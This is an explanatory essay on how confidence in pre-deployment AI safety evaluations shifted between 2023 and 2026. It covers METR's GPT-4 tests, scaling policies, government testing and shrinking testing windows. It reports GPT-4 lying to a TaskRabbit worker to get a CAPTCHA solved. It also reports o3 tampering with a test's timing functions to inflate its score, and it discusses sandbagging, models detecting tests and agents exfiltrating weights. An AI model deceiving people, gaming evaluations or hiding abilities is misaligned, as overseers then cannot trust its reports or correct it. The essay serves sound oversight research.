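# How confidence in pre-deployment AI evaluations changed from 2023 to 2025

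## The first tests before release: GPT-4 in 2023

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities or behaviour before the developer releases the model to the public. Some of these tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon. In 2023, evaluators, AI companies and governments began to treat the results as a basis for deciding whether to release a model. By 2025, several of the same organisations had concluded that the tests could not establish that a model was safe.

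The best-known early case is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it with help from more than 50 outside experts. The outside testers included ARC Evals, a small team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team became a separate organisation called METR in late 2023.

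### The threat and the test

ARC Evals tested for one ability, autonomous replication. A model with this ability could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes (2023) explained in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from early that year, that many plausible routes to a catastrophe involve a model gaining resources, spreading and becoming hard to shut down, perhaps after someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). She acknowledged that the test did not cover other dangers, such as a model that could not run a server but could help someone build a bioweapon.

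The test was appealing because it promised a simple argument for safety. Barnes told her audience that the models of the day were safe because they lacked the ability to do dangerous things, not because they refused to do them. When her team tried to get the models to do such things, they did not refuse. On its website, ARC Evals gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a safety argument, and testers could check that claim by experiment.

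Testing this required a scaffold, a program that gives a model tools and lets it act in many steps, because a language model by itself only produces text. ARC Evals used a simple loop in which GPT-4 wrote a command, and the program ran it on a server and added the result to GPT-4's next input. GPT-4 could run code, reason in writing and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people for small jobs.

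Most of the work went into elicitation, getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes said the team gave the model a task, watched how it failed, asked whether it would have succeeded with slightly different tools, then supplied those tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a researcher acted as its browser. The model wrote an instruction to click on something, and the researcher clicked and typed back what the page showed. Barnes thought this was a fair substitute because real browsing tools were clearly coming, and they had arrived by the time of the interview.

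The researchers also corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes by hand. OpenAI had not let them fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so they fixed errors that fine-tuning would probably remove, such as invented facts. Sometimes they had the model generate several next steps and picked the best. They did this to judge how close GPT-4 was to being able to do the task. If it finished after three corrections, it was close, but if five new kinds of failure appeared, it was a long way off.

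### The TaskRabbit run

OpenAI's system card includes an excerpt from a run that became famous. In it, GPT-4 asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asks, half joking, whether GPT-4 is a robot. GPT-4 writes in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it is one, and replies that it has a vision impairment.

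The fuller transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows much more clearly what the researchers did. They set GPT-4 the task of hiring a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in then required a CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that line and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot, then a second one, and the worker then asked the question about robots. The model composed the excuse without help. The worker's second answer arrived too late, probably because a human browser is slow, and the researcher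 ended the run before GPT-4 had logged in.

The episode showed that GPT-4 could tell a stranger a convincing lie when a task called for one, but it gave no example of GPT-4 completing such a task alone.

### The finding and its limits

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that ARC Evals had found the model "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote more carefully that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this.

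According to the system card, ARC Evals based this finding on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC Evals had also done no fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would require ARC Evals to test that model and fine-tune it, but released GPT-4 before either step was done.

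A technical report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), followed in December. The researchers built four agents, each a model with a scaffold. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried 12 tasks once. This time the researchers overrode refusals but did not help agents that got stuck. Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded and 3 partially succeeded. All nine successes were on four easy tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or a figure on Wikipedia. In the phishing task, which targeted a student who had consented, one GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting.

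Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents to be far from autonomous replication. They also found that the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version. The scaffolds were nearly the same, with an adjustment for the older version's shorter context window. OpenAI's caveat had therefore been correct, and the pre-release test had somewhat understated the released model's abilities, though not by enough to change the finding.

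OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said the company was "committed to independent auditing" and pointed to the system card for some first steps, but the testers did not regard their work as an audit. In a statement in circulation by May 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The exercises had been informal pilots or research collaborations, conducted under a confidentiality agreement. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release. It had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR had taken a similar position earlier, when it was ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center. Its website said then that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

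### What a failed attempt can prove

If a model carries out a phishing attack in a test, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the cause may equally be a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or bad luck. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers drew out everything.

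In one computer security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test draws out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Here it was at least 66 percentage points, and nobody could have inferred that from the first result alone.

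Chance adds a further difficulty, and this one is possible to calculate. Suppose that a tester runs a model on a dangerous task 24 times, that the runs are independent, and that all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of 24 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Even after 24 failures in 24 attempts, the true success rate could thus be as high as about 11.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a user who made 24 attempts of their own would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failures without a success. Most pairings of agent and task in the December 2023 report had only a single failed run, which puts the bound at 95%, so statistics alone rule out almost nothing in those cases.

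Some tests have used larger samples. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported 0% success on replication tasks over 100 trials. If the trials were independent and equally hard, this would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 3%, but they covered several different tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even a low rate can matter after release, when there are far more attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests.

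More runs reduce the role of chance but don't narrow the elicitation gap. The 11.7% figure applies only to one model with one scaffold, one set of prompts and one scoring method. A better scaffold changes p, and the 24 earlier failures don't limit its new value. Kaur (2026) also observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such a rate is not a property of the model, but does not accept that failures are therefore worthless. If a test procedure succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one, a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine.

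The best defence of ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 is that researchers browsed for the model and repaired its errors. If a model still fails with that help, the result is better evidence that it lacks the ability than failures without help would be. But ARC Evals could not know how often its method would catch a model capable of autonomous replication, because no such model was known to exist in early 2023.

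### Doubts and hopes in mid-2023

Barnes had already raised several of the objections that later weakened confidence in these tests in her interview. She said a model might recognise that it was being tested and give whatever answers would get it deployed. She also thought that using a model inside the company, or giving early customers access, could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone, so she wanted companies to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model as well as before deploying one. She expected tools to keep improving after a release, so a model's abilities "might be very different in a year" even if its developer did nothing.

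Barnes had partial answers to these problems. She thought testers could, for a while, rule out deception by showing that a model understood too little about its own situation to attempt it. To account for progress in tools, she hoped to give auditors a fixed budget for enhancing a model and to have companies forecast how far outside developers would get. Companies that guessed too low would be tested more often. She proposed fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In her talk, she argued that a model would have to be extraordinarily capable to resist training that rewarded it for doing the task well. Fine-tuning requires a kind of access that OpenAI had not granted for GPT-4.

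The fullest case for building governance on such tests was *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in May 2023, between the release of GPT-4 and the interview. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write it, as did Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The paper argued that because training gives models abilities their developers neither intend nor foresee, developers and regulators must be able to detect dangers before they can limit them, much as the rules for drugs, cars and airliners rely on product tests. It proposed two kinds of test, one for dangerous capabilities and one for a model's propensity to use them harmfully. It also recommended that developers not deploy a model whose abilities would suffice for extreme harm in the wrong hands unless they had very strong safeguards and very strong assurance of good behaviour.

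Shevlane and colleagues proposed that worrying evaluation results should delay or halt a training run, an idea that companies adopted within months in their responsible scaling policies. They also suggested that regulators could require outside audits, and that industry standards or law could set a minimum period for testing before release, including the time outsiders have with the model. Their discussion of external audits cited work by ARC Evals that METR later asked people not to call an audit.

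They acknowledged that testing might not be enough. Tests could miss capabilities that people discovered only later, as when researchers found, many months after the release of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable. A model that understood its situation could also behave well during a test and then act differently afterwards. The last limitation they listed was overtrust: people might put too much faith in the results and deploy risky models "under a false sense of security".

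## The promises of 2023: scaling policies and the Bletchley testing pledge

Despite these warnings, a company and then a group of governments soon made promises that depended on such tests. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP states which capabilities a developer can handle safely and when it would stop until its protections improve. On 2 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies endorsed a plan to work together on testing new models.

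### From a test result to a decision

ARC Evals (now METR) had been advising several parties on such policies. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it explained the idea in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It said a policy should have five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its examples was a language model that could guide would-be terrorists through the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

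The developer first sets a limit on how capable a model can be before the company's current precautions are inadequate, then names the protections it would need beyond that limit. For a model that could help with bioweapons, ARC Evals said that no user, inside or outside the company, should be able to get that help, and that security should be strong enough that nobody could steal the weights. Evaluations test models for early signs of the dangerous ability, so that the company has warning before a model reaches the limit.

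A company's response depends on which protection it lacks. If it cannot prevent misuse, it lets no one use the model, including its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. Accountability means outsiders can check whether the company has done this and can criticise changes to the policy.

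A scaling policy depends on its tests, because if a test misses a dangerous ability, the company can keep building and deploying more capable models without breaking the policy.

Anthropic built its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary of the policy, a chess program would be at ASL-1. A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for a bioweapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than web search results. Anthropic thought Claude was at this level. A model at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or would show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever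 its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle.

ARC Evals thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. A company would continue development unless tests found dangerous abilities. ARC Evals added in parentheses that this would work "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It also hoped that companies' experience with RSPs would give regulators tried methods to build on.

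ARC Evals was not sure that the tests would be accurate enough. It called the science "very new" and wrote that researchers might not find measures that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. On 26 October, it revised its post on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because some readers feared people would think it offered RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. The revised version states that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient and that RSPs are not meant to replace regulation. Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the thinking behind RSPs, took the same position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), although he believed that good policies could reduce the risk dramatically.

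### The argument over scaling policies

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development. Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than a halt to current work, and that once most had signed up, governments could impose the same rules on the rest.

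Hubinger's argument depended on the claim that, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, capability evaluations "can be done reliably and robustly". He wrote that nobody yet knew how to test reliably what a model would try to do. He therefore argued that companies could rely on capability evaluations while models were too weak to take control from people. After that they would have to stop, unless researchers had learned to understand a model's inner workings well enough to show that it was safe.

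David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed the claim about capability evaluations in a comment that November. He wrote that new elicitation techniques arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system built around a model, called a scaffold, can do much more than the model alone. He said testers were competing against "the entire world's ingenuity". Hubinger conceded that he had probably put the claim too strongly but thought the problem was manageable. He replied that gains from scaffolds did not generally seem large, and that a company could keep its strongest model in-house or share it only with partners whose scaffolds it could test.

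GPT-4 Turbo's score on the software-flaw benchmark later jumped with a new scaffold, which shows that such gains can be very large. If a developer kept a model in-house, fewer people could get better results from it than the testers had, but Barnes had already warned that internal use could be almost as risky as a general release.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter calling for a pause, had a different objection. He wrote that a company that stops until it believes its models are safe is under competitive pressure to resume as soon as possible. He wanted to require developers to show an outside authority that it was safe to proceed.

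ARC Evals had anticipated this pressure. It suggested that an RSP might let a company continue past its limits if less careful rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, called this the "white knight clause". He argued that it destroyed the commitment, because every leading company can find a reason why it should lead. He noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

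Campos also objected that RSPs set no acceptable level of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, requires reactor designs in which core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. ARC Evals had proposed a limit at which a model would let most people with any life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as effectively as people with specialised PhDs could without it. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of those graduates could do so. Anthropic had written that a model at ASL-3 was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

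Campos was right that nobody can tell from such limits how much danger a company has accepted. He proposed that forecasters and risk experts estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a foreign state would steal an ASL-3 model. Those estimates would be much less reliable than the figures for reactors because, as he acknowledged, engineers understand how a reactor can fail far better than anyone understands language models. But if a company published its estimate, outsiders could at least dispute it.

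Hubinger replied that he also thought existing RSPs were insufficient. He judged them by whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier to pass later, and he expected many opportunities to pass it as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there was too little time to wait and that policymakers would mistake weak policies for adequate ones.

### What the participants agreed at Bletchley

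The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of a summit session, set out the testing plan. The countries it lists are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not listed, though it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a separate and broader document, as GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* notes.

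The participants agreed that assessing new models' risks before and after deployment was critical, including by testing for harmful capabilities, and that developers were responsible for safety testing. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluated models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in public testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where safe and appropriate. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), whose first task was to prepare a testing process for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

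The statement did not require companies to hand over particular models, give testers a minimum amount of time or hold back a release after a bad result. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described the agreement as non-binding and said it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that companies should not "mark their own homework" and announced a "historic agreement" under which governments would help test the safety of models before and after release. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was more cautious in the same release: "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability."

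### Access in 2024

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, reviewed AI companies' public statements to see how much access they gave outside evaluators before release, and found very little. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but METR seemed to have had no special access since then. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind, which had apparently shared two Gemini models with UK AISI.

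Google DeepMind had shared only versions with safety training and did not let the testers fine-tune them. If such a model refuses to help, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals or stole the weights. Stein-Perlman argued that testers need deeper access than users will have, because failing to find a dangerous ability with that access is better evidence that users will not find it either.

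Several companies had used external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Stein-Perlman did not consider this a substitute for testing by an evaluation team. He roughly estimated that a red-teamer might spend ten hours experimenting with a model, while an evaluation team brings tests that took 10,000 hours to develop.

By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks, but neither they nor Anthropic had committed to outside capability tests before each release. Anthropic's policy mentioned external audits only among early ideas for ASL-4. OpenAI promised independent third-party audits of its evaluations but didn't say they would happen before deployment, and Google DeepMind said it would "explore" how to involve outsiders. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear what companies had promised UK AISI. He relied on public information, so he could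 have missed confidential tests.

Companies had reasons to be cautious about sharing unreleased models. Doing so increases the risk of leaks, and Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be difficult to provide, but he did not see why it would be difficult to let testers query a model over the internet with its safety filters off.

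### The joint test of o1

Before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the Commerce Department, and UK AISI jointly tested a version of the model and gave the company their initial findings. Their report covered cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, and compared o1 with four models that were already public, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

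| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges, share solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking challenges at the level of a technical non-expert, same scoring | 79% | 90% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks, single attempt | 50% | 67% |

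These results suggest that o1 was about as capable as models already in public use. Its ten-point lead on the public hacking challenges came from only four challenges, and each score had a standard error of about eight points.

To test o1 in biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. o1 did worse than human experts on four sets of questions and about as well on a fifth, which involved reading data from tables. On one of the four sets, about cloning DNA, o1 matched the experts when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

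In a disclaimer, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat their o1 test results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The version they tested had trouble using tools, and although they adjusted their scaffolds to compensate, they thought a version that used tools better might score higher. They also had access for only a limited period. UK AISI used one type of scaffold in its cyber tests and wrote that, because of time constraints, it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

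To conclude that a model is below a limit in its RSP, a company needs to judge the most the model can do with reasonable confidence. UK AISI could not make that judgement. The governments had carried out the kind of testing they had planned at Bletchley, but they could not tell from the results whether o1 was safe to release.

### Government access in 2026

Hubinger had hoped that governments would turn voluntary commitments into law. By late 2025, Sunak, no longer prime minister, opposed doing so. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because companies were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models.

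The US government also made access voluntary, at least on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". That release may come earlier than the public one. The framework applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified test, so a model that could help with bioweapons but not with hacking would not be covered. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

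The government could apply stronger pressure. That same month, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Fable. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that the department lifted the order on 30 June and that Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government. On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the framework voluntary in name only.

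Outsiders cannot easily check how the framework works. The administration finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

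Independent testers have no comparable leverage over companies. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often had to share a single connection to a model and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not run large evaluations in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought the short testing windows and limited access largely resulted from this dependence.

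## Short access and unfinished testing: OpenAI's o1-preview and o3

Testing windows were already short in 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September that year. It was an early version of o1, which the US and UK institutes later tested together, and OpenAI had trained it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. METR tested the model just before its release and found it no more capable than the best public model, but could not tell how much more it might do with a better scaffold.

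### How a new scaffold changed o1-preview's score

According to the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later version on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. METR had 14 days with the early version and 6 with the later one. It also tested o1-mini, a faster model in the same family, in those two weeks.

METR gave the models multi-step tasks in a virtual environment. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. It had trouble using tools and responding to the results. But METR noticed that it was better than public models at writing a piece of code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

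METR adapted the scaffold to those strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The agent's score rose to about that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, in METR's ordinary scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

If a small change could raise the score that much, a larger one might have raised it further, but METR had no time left to test one. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to come from fundamental limits of the model. METR thought a little fine-tuning or more computing power per task would produce better results. It therefore reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the models could do.

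METR also tested o1-preview on seven difficult AI research tasks. The model made real progress on two of them, somewhat less than the best public model, but connection speed problems made the comparison imprecise.

OpenAI rated o1-preview low risk for autonomy and medium risk overall, the highest rating its policy then allowed for release. It based these ratings on its own evaluations and released the model three days after METR stopped testing. METR's doubt about the upper bound of the model's capabilities had no visible effect on the decision to release it.

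### o3 and the time horizon

OpenAI released o3, a more capable reasoning model, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and of a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI also shared some of its own results to help METR interpret its findings.

METR expressed its main result as a time horizon. To calculate one, it has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

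p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length t at which that chance is 50%. The horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. These are the times a person would need, and the agent may work faster or slower. An agent will also complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones.

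The result for o3 was higher than for any other public model and above METR's projection from earlier trends. But METR found cheating attempts in roughly 1% of all runs and scored the successful ones as zero. On a task to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes another case, in which o3 retrieved reference values that the test had already computed.

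The tampering also made METR consider whether a model that falsifies a score to look better might, in other circumstances, hide an ability and score too low. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that it had done this deliberately, but thought that outputs alone might not reveal it. Detecting this reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but OpenAI's summary of METR's report includes a general warning that outsiders can give only limited assurances of safety by testing a fully trained model. For stronger assurances, METR thought it might be important to test models during development, test them for sandbagging and allow for known elicitation gaps.

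The time horizon was also likely to become harder to measure. In the forum discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than two months before o3, had a horizon of 54 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months from 1.5 hours, they would reach about 16 hours within a year (1.5 × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 16), and METR's main set of tasks could no longer measure them.

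By June 2026, the treatment of cheating affected the result more than any other choice in the calculation. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month and got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR considers the test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

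### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

On 11 April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently been given only days for evaluations, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report quoted a current tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

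The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further criticisms from the report. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models on specialised data to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

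OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

OpenAI's figures for o1-preview weaken its answer about checkpoints. With 12 attempts at each task, a near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. At professional level the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and neither version solved any college-level challenges. The increase did not change OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI had also tested a version without the added safety training, and the final version did only about as well as that one. But an outside group with access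 to only the near-final version would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability.

The complaint about time is harder to check. A blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published dates with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Together with the system cards, they give this picture:

| Model and release | Start of outside testing | METR's testing window |
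|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 7 months before release, when recruiting began | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | about 2.5 months before | – |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | about 6 weeks before | 14 days (early version), 6 days (later version) |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | – | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | – | 15 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | at least 4 weeks before | 3 weeks |

The six months for GPT-4 and the days for o3 measure different things. OpenAI did not state how long each outside expert had access to GPT-4. The 15 days for o3 is one group's window, and METR's report put the work at three weeks. Windows of a few days had also occurred before April 2025, when METR spent only six days with the later version of o1-preview.

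Even so, the newspaper's sources seem to have been right about the trend. The whole period of outside testing shrank from about seven months for GPT-4 to about six weeks for o1-preview. The access windows were also short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, introduced in July 2025, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR had 15 days with o3, which is less than that even if all of them were business days.

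### What more time would fix

With more time, METR's researchers could have worked through the o1-preview failures that looked fixable and repeated the AI research tasks over a faster connection. A company can give testers more time by sharing the model with them earlier or releasing it later.

But the elicitation gap also depends on what people learn after testing ends. Outside developers soon used new scaffolds such as AIDE to make o1-preview substantially better at programming. With another month, METR might have found some of those improvements and reported a higher score, but later scaffolds could still have raised the score further. To keep its assessment current, a company has to retest a released model as elicitation improves.

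OpenAI's policy is to treat the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers had seen.

This makes it difficult to justify a release by test results alone. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A lower bound on the model's capabilities cannot establish that, even if the bound is below the threshold. OpenAI also had to judge how much more capable o3 might be with better elicitation, and in biology it had little room for error. It wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at High.

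To narrow the gap, OpenAI tested different scaffolds and prompts and trained "helpful-only" versions of the models that would answer harmful requests. Removing refusals does not teach a model to do a dangerous task better, though fine-tuning it on biological data might. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had not extended tests with this kind of fine-tuning to its newer models.

### Dangers before release

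In January 2025, three months before the o3 test, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing at release misses some dangers however long it lasts. It compared AI with products such as cars and toys, which their makers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company that built it.

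METR described three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model's weights and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse the model in secret. Or the model, working as an agent inside the company, could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. If a company tests the model only after its staff have begun using it, the results come too late to prevent any of this. In 2023, Barnes had made a similar point about internal use.

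Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can end the risks from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but thieves can take the weights any time after training, even if nobody is using them. METR pointed out that developers of nuclear technology and researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work.

METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it and avoid building models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, it said, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also urged them to secure the weights before developing more powerful models, monitor how staff and AI agents used them, publish their policies and protect whistleblowers much better.

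METR did not want companies to stop testing models before release, although it called for these measures "instead of more pre-deployment testing". It conceded in its footnotes that such tests could prevent many harms, including customers using a model for cybercrime, and were probably necessary, though not sufficient. It emphasised the other measures because companies had neglected them.

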